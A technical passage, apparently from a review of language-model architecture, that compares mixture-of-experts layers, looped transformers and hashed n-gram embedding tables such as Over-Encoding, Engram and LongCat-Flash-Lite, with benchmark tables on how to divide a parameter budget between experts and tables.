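Looping, or running the same layer repeatedly, leaves a network with few parameters for the computation it does, and experts can add more. A 12-layer transformer with a width of 1,024 has about 101 million parameters in its feed-forward blocks. If a single layer runs 12 times instead, the amount of arithmetic is the same, but the network has only 8.4 million feed-forward parameters. Making the block 12 times as large would restore the original number but also multiply the arithmetic by 12. If the layer instead has 12 experts of the original size and runs one in each pass, it has 101 million feed-forward parameters with almost no extra computation.

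The router selects an expert again in each pass, as in *DyLoMo-DiT* (2026), a looped image generator. The network could therefore use a different expert each time, like an ordinary transformer with separate feed-forward blocks, or reuse the same expert to repeat a procedure.

The Sparse Universal Transformer (2023) and MoEUT (2024) put experts into the shared layers of a looped transformer. This is close to the recurrent experts that Shazeer and colleagues suggested in 2017, except that the repetition runs through the network's depth rather than from word to word. According to *How to Loop MoE* (2026), MoEUT repeats a group of layers instead of a single layer, and its smaller versions use groups of two.

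*How to Loop MoE* describes another variant, in which all passes share one large pool of experts but each has its own attention parameters. When the experts hold most of the parameters, separate attention parameters add relatively little storage. Sharing experts can also shrink an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Zhu and colleagues mention Megrez2, which reuses experts across its layers to fit on devices with limited memory.

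More passes do not automatically improve such a model. In a test reported in *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a model with about 100 million parameters ran its layers three times instead of once. This tripled the computation but raised perplexity from 26.3 to 27.6, a loss increase of 0.05 nats. That version used none of the paper's techniques for stabilising the loop. A common technique is to scale down the changes that each pass makes. DyLoMo-DiT divides them by the number of passes, which keeps repeated updates from building up, and loops only the middle layers.

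The benefit of further passes probably also has a limit. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) replaces the parameter count in the usual formula with an effective count that rises with the number of passes but approaches a fixed maximum. In the formula of Schwethelm and colleagues, the effective count would grow without limit. The two formulas can give similar results for the small numbers of passes researchers have tested, but a maximum is more plausible because one set of parameters cannot replace an unlimited number of different layers.

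### How far facts and reasoning separate

These experiments suggest a simple rule that parameters help a model store facts and computation helps it reason. The controlled tests support this rule, especially those using phone books, biographies and arithmetic expressions, but real tasks fit it less well.

Researchers disagree about which tasks count as reasoning. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most likely continuation of a short description. Jelassi and colleagues count it as a reasoning test, but Nakamura and colleagues treat it as a test of memory, and in their experiments performance on it improved steadily as they added experts. The results can still be consistent, because Jelassi and colleagues compared models with the same total parameters, which gives the dense models much more computation, while Nakamura and colleagues added experts at a fixed level of computation.

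Experts can also improve reasoning at a given level of computation. Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal perplexity instead of equal size. The models with experts answered factual questions better than the dense ones and reasoned about as well, and they needed fewer active parameters to reach that perplexity. Adding experts can therefore improve performance on both kinds of task without increasing the computation per token, at least until the decline that Nakamura and colleagues observed. Cheng and colleagues found that even lookup tables, which do no arithmetic on what they store, improved reasoning scores.

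Conversely, computation can improve answers to factual questions. The smaller Ouro model scored 41% on MMLU after one pass, 60% after two and 67% after four, using the same stored parameters each time. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because a model trained to use only one pass would probably score higher than 41%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the gains were largest in subjects that require more reasoning. Still, many questions require a model to find several stored facts and combine them, which takes both storage and computation.

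Models with the same parameter count, computation and training loss can also differ in reasoning because of their training settings. Nakamura and colleagues trained one design, with 2 of 16 experts active, at several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the parameters. Among models with the same training loss, factual recall was nearly the same, but those trained at lower rates were better at mathematics.

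## Large input tables indexed by several tokens

Adding rows to the input table increases a model's parameters and, unlike adding experts, doesn't require a router. But it is difficult to find enough useful rows to add.

### Why single tokens run out

A vocabulary already contains the most frequent pieces of text, so each new token is rarer than the ones before it. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under this rule, the rarer half of an 800,000-word vocabulary takes up half the table, but the model reads those rows for only about 5% of the words in a text. Each new token also adds arithmetic at the output.

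A table indexed by runs of several tokens, called n-grams, can have many more entries without changing the vocabulary. With 50,280 tokens there are about 2.5 billion possible pairs and 127 trillion possible triples. A pair and a triple end at almost every position in a text, so the model uses these tables at almost every step. The extra entries also help with common tokens. "Bank" can have one vector after "river" and another after "savings", which helps distinguish the two meanings before the first layer runs.

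A table with a separate row for every pair of tokens would be far too large. At a width of 1,024, it would have 2.6 trillion parameters, and most of its rows would be for pairs that never occur.

### From tokens to a row number

The usual solution is a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any n-gram into one of m row numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number, and xₜ is the ID of the current token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a common rule is

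row = (xₜ + V × xₜ₋₁ + V² × xₜ₋₂ + …) mod m

with one term for each of the n tokens. The sum is different for every n-gram of that length. "Mod m" takes the remainder after division by m, which is always between 0 and m − 1.

Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, "New" is number 17 and "York" is number 42. After reading "New York", the model calculates 42 + 100 × 17 = 1,742. If the table for pairs has 97 rows, the model divides 1,742 by 97 and uses the remainder, 93, as the row number. It adds the vector in that row to the ordinary embedding of "York" and passes the sum to the first layer. If the table is narrower than the model, a small trained matrix first expands the vector to the right width.

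There are 10,000 possible pairs and only 97 rows, so about 103 pairs share each row. Token 39 after token 18, for example, gives 1,839, which also leaves a remainder of 93. The two pairs collide, meaning they get the same vector. Training adjusts that vector for both, so the more frequent pair has more influence on it.

A second table with a different number of rows separates most of these pairs. With 99 rows, "New York" goes to row 59 and the other pair to row 57. Two pairs collide in both tables only if their numbers differ by 97 × 99 = 9,603, so each pair shares both rows with at most one other pair. The model adds the vectors from the two tables, which gives nearly every pair its own sum. But these sums are all built from the same 196 vectors, so the model cannot learn an arbitrary vector for each of the 10,000 pairs.

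The number of rows also matters. With 100 rows, the same as the vocabulary size, "New York" and every other pair ending in "York" would go to row 42. The table would then contain no information about the preceding token.

*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder version of this problem by comparing two tables of about 3.2 million rows. One had exactly 64 times as many rows as the vocabulary has tokens, so the row depended only on the current token and the remainder when the previous token's ID is divided by 64. After 50 billion training tokens, this table had lowered the loss by 0.012 nats and the other by 0.036 nats.

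The difference is likely due to the first table giving every token exactly 64 rows. All the pairs ending in a common token have to share those rows, while a rare token's rows are almost unused. The number of collisions cannot explain the difference, because about 790 possible pairs share each row in both tables.

### Over-Encoding and the size of the table

Huang and colleagues' design, Over-Encoding, adds vectors for the last two and the last three tokens to the ordinary embedding. It divides each large table into several narrower ones with slightly different numbers of rows. The output table stays the same.

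They tested several versions on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, 260 million of them active, and trained each version on 500 billion tokens:

| Tables added | Added parameters | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.554 | 2.924 |
| Pairs: one table of 3.2 million rows | 3.3 billion | 2.511 | 2.887 |
| Pairs: two tables of 3.2 million rows, half the width | 3.3 billion | 2.503 | 2.877 |
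| Pairs and triples: two tables each, 3.2 million rows, a quarter of the width | 3.3 billion | 2.495 | 2.870 |
| Pairs: one table of 12.8 million rows | 13.1 billion | 2.493 | 2.881 |
| Pairs and triples: two tables each, 12.8 million rows, a quarter of the width | 13.1 billion | 2.472 | 2.862 |

The arrangement of the tables mattered about as much as their size. A model with four narrow tables totaling 3.3 billion parameters had almost the same training loss as a model with a single table of 13.1 billion, and a lower validation loss.

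For a single table of pairs, Huang and colleagues varied the number of rows from 20,000 to 12.8 million and found that the training loss followed a simple curve:

L = 2.6754 − 0.0256 × log₁₀(S)

where S is the number of rows in the ordinary table and the table of pairs together. Each doubling of S lowers the loss by about 0.008 nats. Going from 50,280 rows to 12.8 million takes eight doublings, which gives the measured improvement of 0.061. Unlike the gains from experts in 2017, the gain per doubling did not shrink within this range, but it was small from the start.

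The ordinary embedding is still necessary. When Huang and colleagues removed it and kept only the table of pairs, the loss after 50 billion tokens was 2.785, worse than the 2.714 of a model without n-grams. They suggest that without the ordinary embedding, the model cannot distinguish between pairs that share a row.

Large tables also need a lot of training text. In a dense 1-billion-parameter model, Over-Encoding with 12.8 million rows lowered the loss by 0.12 nats after 400 billion tokens and by 0.14 after 1 trillion. A dense 400-million-parameter model with the same number of rows matched the loss of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. This supports the weak form of the claim about parameters, since the tables added less than 0.5% to the arithmetic in the mixture models in which the researchers measured it. But training was 5% to 8% slower, mainly because the devices had to exchange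 the vectors.

Test scores improved less consistently than the loss. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on five tests rose from 51.0% to 52.4%. In a model with 7 billion, the loss fell by nearly as much, but accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 60.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that experts and tables partly store the same information.

In another mixture-of-experts model, with about 4 billion parameters and a table of 36 million rows, factual recall improved the most, as with experts. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.0% on TriviaQA, from 40.6% to 46.2% on school mathematics problems, and from 37.1% to 39.5% on the BBH reasoning tests.

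### Larger output vocabularies

The same idea works much less well at the output. Huang and colleagues first tested it on an artificial language with three characters and a known grammar, which let them check whether each generated sentence was valid. Reading three characters at a time at the input helped both a model with 85 million parameters and one with 2.4 million. Predicting three at a time helped the larger model but made the smaller one worse. They suggest that having to predict more detail hurts a model that already has trouble fitting its data.

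For ordinary text they developed Over-Decoding, which trains a model to predict the next two tokens together. A full output table for pairs would need V² rows, so the method gives the pair (a, b) the score h · e(a) + h · e′(b), where h is the model's last vector and e and e′ are two tables of ordinary size. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the sum over all pairs in the softmax splits into two separate sums:

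Σₐ Σᵦ exp(h · e(a) + h · e′(b)) = Σₐ exp(h · e(a)) × Σᵦ exp(h · e′(b))

The loss for the pair is therefore the sum of two ordinary losses, and the model computes 2V scores instead of V². This still doubles the usual work at the output during training. When generating text, the model uses only the prediction for the next token.

Models trained this way were worse than ordinary ones for about the first 200 billion tokens. After 500 billion, their next-token loss was 0.005 nats lower than that of ordinary models at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.002 nats lower at 7 billion, and test scores were mixed. The input tables had improved the smaller model about 16 times as much.

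Predicting further ahead did seem to help once the model had large input tables. Huang and colleagues combined Over-Encoding with another method of predicting two tokens, in which an extra part of the network predicts the second. Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.7%, although next-token loss also rose slightly. Without the input tables, the same method raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

### Computing the vectors with a second model

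A hashed table learns each row separately, so it learns little about n-grams that rarely appear. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (Yu et al., 2025) introduces SCONE, a method that instead computes the vectors with a second neural network. SCONE selects a set of frequent n-grams, and during training the second network takes the tokens of an n-gram as input and outputs its vector. Since all n-grams share this network's parameters, what it learns from one can improve the vectors of others.

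After training, designers use the second network to compute the vector of every selected n-gram once and store it in a table, as Jozefowicz and colleagues did with their spelling-based vectors. They can improve the vectors by selecting more n-grams or enlarging the second network, and neither change adds arithmetic when the finished model runs.

With 1 billion parameters in its main model, SCONE outperformed an ordinary 1.9-billion-parameter model on several collections of text and needed about half the computation and half the chip memory to run. These figures cover only the finished model. During training, the second network also has to run, which can take more computation than the finished model saves.

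At a rough estimate of the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token, the main model takes 6 billion FLOPs per token and the ordinary model 11.4 billion. The second network can therefore use 5.4 billion before SCONE needs more training computation than the ordinary model. If the second network processes three tokens for every position in the text, it reaches that limit with only 300 million parameters. With 1 billion, it would take 18 billion FLOPs per position, and SCONE would need about twice as much training computation as the ordinary model.

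Filling the table takes much less computation. Under the same assumptions, computing 1 billion vectors would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about 0.5% of the computation needed to train the main model on 200 billion tokens. The finished model saves about 1.8 billion FLOPs on every token it processes. It would have to process about seven tokens for each training token before the saving exceeded the extra computation used in training. A widely used model can easily process that many, but a research model may not.

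### A separate vector for each layer

Google's small Gemma models index their input tables by a single token but store a separate vector for every layer. This adds parameters by storing more numbers per token instead of adding rows. Google calls these vectors per-layer embeddings.

According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest model, E2B, has 2.34 billion parameters in these tables and 400 million in its ordinary embedding table. A blog post, *Gemma 4* (2026), gives the dimensions of these tables as 262,144 tokens × 256 numbers × 35 layers, which agrees with the 2.34 billion figure. For each token, the model reads 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers from the tables.

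The "E" in E2B stands for "effective". The model has 2.3 billion effective parameters but about 5 billion in total, because the effective count leaves out the per-layer tables. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* explains this distinction for the previous generation, in which a device's ordinary processor can handle the tables and only the core parameters need to be in the accelerator's memory.

A model can add these vectors selectively, depending on the context. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe how this works in a related model. If h is the token's vector after a layer has processed it and p is its per-layer vector, the update is

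h ← h + normalise(W_up (g ⊙ p)), with g = GELU(W_gate h)

The model multiplies h by the matrix W_gate and applies the function GELU, which suppresses negative numbers, to get a gate g. It then multiplies g and p number by number (⊙). A number in p has little effect if the corresponding number in g is near zero, so the context determines which parts of the stored vector the model uses. Finally, W_up converts the result to the width of h.

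If E2B uses the same gate, with 256 numbers in p and 1,536 in h, the two matrices take about 0.8 million multiply-adds per layer, or 28 million across all 35 layers. This is about 1.5% of the arithmetic in the rest of the network, which has 1.87 billion parameters.

The newer E2B roughly matches the much larger Gemma 3 27B on a range of tests, but this is weak evidence for how much the tables help, because E2B also writes out its reasoning before it answers and was trained differently.

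Schechter Vera and colleagues made a more direct comparison with EmbeddingGemma 2, which turns text, images and sound into vectors for search and classification. They replaced the separate per-layer table with a small matrix that computes each p from the ordinary input vector. This reduced the resources the model needed and improved the results. The result may not apply to E2B, because a model that compares documents may need fewer stored facts than one that writes text, and because images and sounds have no token IDs with which to look up a row.

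### Stored counts in place of learned vectors

The vectors in a table need not be learned. *THE COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, October 2026) introduced COUNT, which stores how often particular tokens followed each n-gram in a large body of text. COUNT uses the same kind of statistics as the older 5-gram models, but as an input to a transformer.

The table covers runs of one to six tokens and lists up to 32 of the most frequent next tokens for each. To turn a list into a vector, the model takes the top eight tokens, multiplies each one's row in the output table by its score, and adds up the results. The score is usually the share of times that the token came next. If "City" followed "New York" 30% of the time and "Times" followed it 10% of the time, for example, the vector would begin

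0.3 × e(City) + 0.1 × e(Times) + …

where e is a row of the output table. The model computes such a vector for each of the stored runs that match the end of the text, up to six in all, and averages them. It then adds the average to the current token's ordinary embedding. The output table already exists, so the method adds no learned parameters, and training never has to change the stored counts.

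The largest table takes up 797 GB of host memory, the ordinary memory of the computer that houses the AI chips. It includes every run of tokens that appeared at least 265 times, after rare longer runs were removed. Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. Standard transformers would need 46% to 89% more training computation to reach the same loss. To match the loss on answers to test questions, they would need 6% to 56% more.

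Part of this advantage probably comes from more data. The counts cover the full Dolma 3 corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, but even the largest model was trained on about 51 billion. The table therefore summarises more than 100 times as much text as the standard transformer was trained on. Current models train on many trillions of tokens, so at their scale the difference in data would be much smaller, and the advantage might be too.

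The researchers also compared COUNT with learned n-gram tables. For a given number of learned parameters, COUNT usually had the lowest loss. This is the relevant comparison when memory on the AI chips is the limit, but it leaves out the storage needed for the counts. In the largest models, the learned table took up 2.2 GB, and the counts took up about 370 times as much. The learned table was also much smaller than the tables in Over-Encoding, so the comparison does not show that counts use storage more efficiently.

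Magnusson and colleagues also tried averaging the network's predictions with those from the counts, as earlier researchers had done with 5-gram models, but adding the counts at the input worked better. This is probably because the network can learn when the counts are misleading, whereas a fixed average gives them the same weight everywhere.

The trained model can also switch to another table without further training. With a table less than a tenth the size of the original 797 GB one, the 1-billion-parameter model was still better than a standard transformer. Mixing in counts from mathematical, medical or legal text, with a weight of one quarter, lowered the loss on questions in each field. Accuracy rose on average in mathematics and law, but the results in medicine were mixed. The lookups slowed training by 2% to 7%.

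The numbers in COUNT's table are not clearly parameters, because nobody trains them, but Chelba and colleagues counted similar statistics as parameters in 2013. As with the learned tables, storing more information improved the predictions with hardly any additional arithmetic.

### Tables addressed by the hidden state

All these tables use the tokens as the address. Memory layers instead use the hidden state, the vector the network has computed for a token so far. The layer turns it into a query, compares the query with a learned key for each row, and reads the rows with the best matches. With a million keys of 512 numbers, this would take 512 million multiply-adds per token. In 2019, Lample and colleagues reduced this computation with product keys. The layer splits the query into two halves and compares each half with its own list of 1,000 half-keys. Each pair of half-keys, one from each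 list, is the address of one row, so 2,000 comparisons cover a million rows. A row's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the k best rows must combine half-keys from the top k of each list. The search takes about 0.5 million multiply-adds, plus a small amount of computation to compare those combinations.

A memory layer can read the same row for two phrases with the same meaning and no words in common, which an n-gram table cannot do. Memory Layers at Scale, a 2024 study from Meta, used up to 128 billion parameters in such layers and found the largest gains on factual questions. UltraMem, a 2024 design from ByteDance, spreads several smaller memories through the network and improves how they score their keys. But the model has to run all the earlier layers before it can select a memory layer's rows. An n-gram table's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching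 the vectors before the network runs.

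## Dividing a parameter budget between experts and tables

The n-gram tables described so far added parameters to a model that otherwise stayed the same. When storage is fixed, every row added to a table leaves less room for experts. Neither tables nor experts add much arithmetic per token, so a designer has to decide which improves the model more. Cheng and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Peking University, and a team at the Chinese company Meituan both published answers to this question in January 2026.

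### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng and colleagues call their table Engram. Unlike Over-Encoding, the earlier design by Huang and colleagues, it adds its vectors inside the network instead of at the input, and it has a gate that can suppress them.

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in form. Tokenizers usually give separate IDs to "Apple", "apple", and "apple" with a space in front. Engram treats all three as one token when it looks up a phrase, although the ordinary embedding and output tables still keep them separate. Merging shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%, which reduces the number of possible pairs by about 41% and of possible triples by about 55%.

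Next, Engram hashes the last two tokens and, separately, the last three, using eight hash functions for each to reduce the effect of collisions. In the 27-billion-parameter model described below, it joins the 16 rows selected by these hashes into a single vector e of 1,280 numbers.

A phrase always retrieves the same vector, even if it has several meanings or shares its rows with more common phrases. Engram therefore compares e with h, the vector that the network has computed for the token so far:

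α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d)

The trained matrix W_K converts e to the model's width d. RMSNorm rescales a vector so its numbers have a typical size of 1, and the sigmoid function σ gives a gate value α between 0 and 1. A second matrix, W_V, converts e into the vector that Engram multiplies by α. A small convolution mixes in the results from three earlier positions, and the model adds the total to h.

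Ignoring RMSNorm's learned weights, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate value of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07, so a small change in direction can open or close the gate. In the examples Cheng and colleagues plotted, the gate opened at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

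One experiment tested where to put the table by adding 1.6 billion table parameters to a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters. The loss was 1.808 without the table and 1.770 with it in layer 2, the best single position. In layer 1, no attention has run yet, so the hidden state h contains no context for the gate to use. In later layers, the network has already done much of the work that a lookup could have saved. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

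### The best split at a fixed size

These tests made the model larger, so they do not show whether tables are better than experts. To compare the two, Cheng and colleagues kept the numbers of total and active parameters fixed and divided the inactive parameters between experts and tables. Their models had 5.7 and 9.9 billion total parameters, about a tenth of which were active.

The loss formed a U-shaped curve when plotted against the share given to experts, at both model sizes. The best models had 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters in the table. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 20% in the table. With 60% in the table, the models did about as well as with experts alone, although the smaller one had only 46 of its 106 experts left. Tables larger than that made the loss worse.

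The improvement of 0.0139 nats is about 0.8% of the loss. For a model with the same ratio of total to active parameters, the scaling laws discussed earlier predict that doubling the total would lower the loss by 1.3% to 2.0%. Moving a fifth of the inactive parameters from experts to tables therefore gave very roughly half the benefit of doubling the total, without increasing storage.

All the models on the curve have the same total number of parameters and do the same amount of arithmetic per token, yet their losses differ. A model's quality therefore also depends on how it uses its inactive parameters.

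### The comparison at 27 billion parameters

Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. Engram-27B has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72, and the parameters saved went into a 5.7-billion-parameter table. Engram-40B has the same number of experts and an 18.5-billion-parameter table. All the models compared have 3.8 billion active parameters.

| | Dense, 4.1 billion | Experts only, 26.7 billion | Engram-27B, 26.7 billion | Engram-40B, 39.5 billion |
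|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35.5% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval (code) | 26.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

Engram-27B beat the experts-only model on every test in this comparison, including those not shown here. The abstract gives the improvement on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the scores in the table differ by 3.0. Replacing some of the experts with a table lowered the loss by 0.012 nats, which is small compared with the 0.134-nat drop from the dense model to the experts-only model.

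Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with simple factual questions. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, which tests reasoning, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual knowledge. The two models have the same total number of parameters, so the small gains on facts fit the earlier finding that a model's capacity for facts depends mainly on that total, but this finding doesn't explain the gain in reasoning.

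Engram-40B had a lower loss than Engram-27B but did worse on some tests, including both coding tests. Cheng and colleagues suspect that it needed more training, because its lead in training loss was still growing when training ended. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra 12.8 billion parameters would have been more useful as experts, because it doesn't include an experts-only model with 39.5 billion parameters.

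### Switching the table off

To find out what the table stores, the researchers switched off its output in the finished model. The model kept 29% of its original performance on TriviaQA and up to 44% on other factual tests. It kept 81% to 93% on reading tests, where the answer is in the text provided, with the highest figure on a Chinese test called C3.

Engram-27B relies on its table for facts, but a model can learn facts without one, since the experts-only model scored almost as well on TriviaQA. Storing the same facts in Engram-27B's experts as well would not have helped it during training. Switching off the table can also cause errors unrelated to missing facts, because the rest of the network was trained with it. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues reported only the factual and reading tests.

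### Why a lookup might help reasoning

They attribute the gain in reasoning to the table saving layers. They reproduce an example from earlier research in which a transformer reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first three layers, the model's vector for "Wales" represents a country. It represents the title by layers 4 and 5, and Diana only in layer 6. If a lookup can supply the meaning of a common phrase in layer 2, later layers are free for other work. In this case, a table of three-token phrases could supply only the title, and attention would still have to connect it to "Diana".

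Cheng and colleagues applied the output table to the vectors in each layer and found that Engram's early layers were already closer to the model's final prediction than those of the experts-only model. They also measured the similarity between layers using centered kernel alignment, and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to about layer 12 of the experts-only model. This comparison used the last tokens of names, where a table of phrases should help most, so the difference in depth may be smaller in ordinary text.

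A related argument is that tables free attention from assembling nearby words into phrases, so it can concentrate on distant text. To test this, the researchers took an earlier checkpoint of Engram-27B whose loss equalled that of the finished experts-only model, and trained both on longer texts. Engram then scored 97.0% on finding several pieces of information in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the experts-only model, and 87.2% compared with 77.0% on following chains of variable assignments. The experts-only model was slightly better at finding a single piece, at 100% against 97.6%.

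All of this fits the explanation, but removing a layer tests it more directly. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lngram*, using their own related table in a model with 2 billion parameters. With 23 layers and a table, the model averaged 52.1% on five tests, compared with 51.5% for an experts-only model with 24 layers, though it did worse on two of the five. With all 24 layers, the table raised the average to 52.9%. The table therefore made up for one missing layer, much less than the seven-layer shift in Engram-27B might suggest.

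### LongCat-Flash-Lite and its twin

Meituan's team put a much larger share of its model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, into tables. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* reports that 31.4 billion of the model's 68.5 billion parameters are in n-gram tables. The model uses the Over-Encoding design, so the vectors enter at the input without a gate.

The team also trained a second model with the same total number of parameters, but used all the embedding-table parameters for additional experts instead. The table below compares the two models after 1.3 trillion training tokens, about an eighth of LongCat-Flash-Lite's main training run.

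| Test | Experts only | With tables |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.8% | 64.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| BBH | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| GSM8K | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 28.7% | 31.1% |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 30.2% | 30.0% |

The model with tables scored higher on nine of the paper's eleven tests. Its twin scored higher on MMLU, by 0.8 points, and on MultiPL-E, by 0.2. The 5.1-point gain on BBH was among the largest, as the BBH gain was with Engram. Two groups with different designs found a similar gain in reasoning, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

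### When tables beat more experts

The same paper examines when this exchange helps. The team trained each model on 300 billion tokens and compared every model that had tables with an experts-only model of the same total size.

In models with few experts, adding more experts lowered the loss more than adding a table. But each further reduction in loss required a larger increase in expert parameters than the last, so once a model had many experts, a table became the better use of additional parameters. At the smallest model size, 280 million active parameters, tables worked well when added to a model with about 12 times as many total parameters.

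As the tables grew, their advantage shrank and eventually disappeared. For these small models, the two curves crossed when total parameters were slightly more than 20 times the active ones. The team estimates that the tables held about half of all parameters at that point and recommends never exceeding that share.

Wider models could make use of larger tables. With 280 million active parameters, tables always did worse than experts once the ratio of total to active parameters exceeded 30. With 790 million, tables still did better than experts at that ratio on every measure except loss on English validation text. With 1.3 billion, tables still did clearly better at a ratio of 50.

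Greater depth, by contrast, reduced the tables' advantage over experts. The team trained models with the equivalent of 20, 40 and 80 ordinary layers, keeping tables at half of all parameters, and the advantage shrank markedly beyond 40 layers. This is probably because the table's vectors enter only at the input. Every layer then adds its output to the same running total, so the vectors make up less and less of it. Engram's second table, in layer 15 of 30, may reduce this problem.

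The vectors can also be too small relative to the output of the first attention layer, which is added to them. In an early version, that output was about ten times as large as the embedding. Scaling up or normalising the embedding lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats, more than the gain from the best split in Engram's allocation experiment. Poor scaling could therefore easily make a table lose a comparison it would otherwise win.

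The team also tried per-layer embeddings like those in Google's Gemma models. These did worse than n-gram tables of the same size placed at the input. Giving every layer its own n-gram table brought no consistent improvement and added computation.

### Comparing the two limits

The two papers' figures can't be compared directly. Engram works best when the table holds 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters, whereas Meituan sets an upper limit of 50% of total parameters.

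Inactive parameters make up about 90% of the total in Engram's allocation experiment. The optimal share for tables is therefore 18% to 23% of all parameters. Tables and experts do equally well when tables take 60% of the inactive parameters, or about 54% of the total, which is close to Meituan's break-even limit of 50%. Meituan's figure is approximate. With a starting ratio of 12, a crossing at a ratio of 20 would mean a share of 40%, and a crossing at 24 would mean 50%.

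LongCat-Flash-Lite, with 46% of its parameters in tables, should then be only slightly better than its twin, but it was clearly better on most tests. Its width may explain this, since the break-even point rose with width in Meituan's scaling experiments, and LongCat-Flash-Lite has more active parameters (2.9 to 4.5 billion) than any model in those experiments. The comparison includes only two models, though, so a table half as large might have worked even better.

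Later models have used quite different shares:

| Model | Table parameters | Total, including tables | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram-27B | 5.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 21% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 68.5 billion | 46% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 135 billion | 1.6 trillion | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 176 billion | 29% |

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card for its much larger successor, repeats the principles that a model should have enough experts before it gets tables and that tables should stay within an optimal range. It states that a model built this way is better than an experts-only model of equal size, but gives no scores for the experts-only model. With about 48 billion active parameters, LongCat-2.0 is far wider than its predecessor, so based on Meituan's finding about width, its tables could have had a larger share than 8%. The model card does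 not explain why Meituan chose 8%.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has a single n-gram layer in layer 2, the best position in Engram's tests. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen Team, reports that larger tables kept lowering the loss, but accuracy on tests levelled off. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the split with the lowest loss did not have the best accuracy. Cheng and colleagues and Meituan's team both derived their recommended shares from loss, so a different share may produce a more capable model.

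### Tests by other groups

Two groups not involved in Engram have compared it with experts-only models of the same total size. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested it at two sizes. Both groups moved about a quarter of the routed experts' parameters into the table. Each group's scores are averages over a different set of tests.

| Test | Total parameters | Training tokens | Experts only | Engram |
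|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 2 billion | 35 billion | 51.46% | 52.25% |
| Cheng, Guan and colleagues | 2.8 billion | 100 billion | 51.95% | 52.43% |
| Cheng, Guan and colleagues | 0.92 billion | 50 billion | 45.62% | 45.03% |

The gains are much smaller than in the 27-billion-parameter comparison, and at the smallest size Engram did worse than the experts-only model. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suspect that its table was too small, so too many phrases shared rows. However, the whole deficit comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which the experts-only model scored 55.9% and Engram 47.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so BoolQ is of little use for comparing models of this size. On the other eight tests, Engram was ahead by an average of 0.5 points. In a second pair of models of the same size, Engram and the experts-only model were level when BoolQ was excluded.

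Some of the gain at 2 billion parameters may come from extra computation. Because of Engram's extra matrices, the model with Engram had about 40 million more active parameters per token than the experts-only model, an increase of nearly 10%. In Engram-27B, these matrices hold about 33 million parameters, less than 1% of the active total.

Zheng and colleagues' table, Lngram, computes its addresses from the hidden state instead of the token IDs. The model turns each group of four numbers in the hidden state into a four-bit symbol by recording which of them are positive. Two or three successive symbols from the same group form an address. A group has 16 possible symbols, so there are only 4,096 possible runs of three, and each can have its own row without hashing. Because Lngram doesn't need token IDs, it also works for images.

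Lngram again did best with about 25% of the sparse parameters in the table, although the researchers tried only 15%, 25% and 35%. Its advantage over the experts-only model seemed to shrink with more training. On the four tests used in both experiments, it led by an average of 1.5 points after 35 billion tokens and 0.5 points after 140 billion. If tables mainly help a model learn common phrases sooner, comparisons on short training runs will exaggerate their value. LongCat-Flash-Lite's results after 1.3 trillion tokens suggest that some of the benefit lasts, at least in larger models.

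### Copying the table from a larger model

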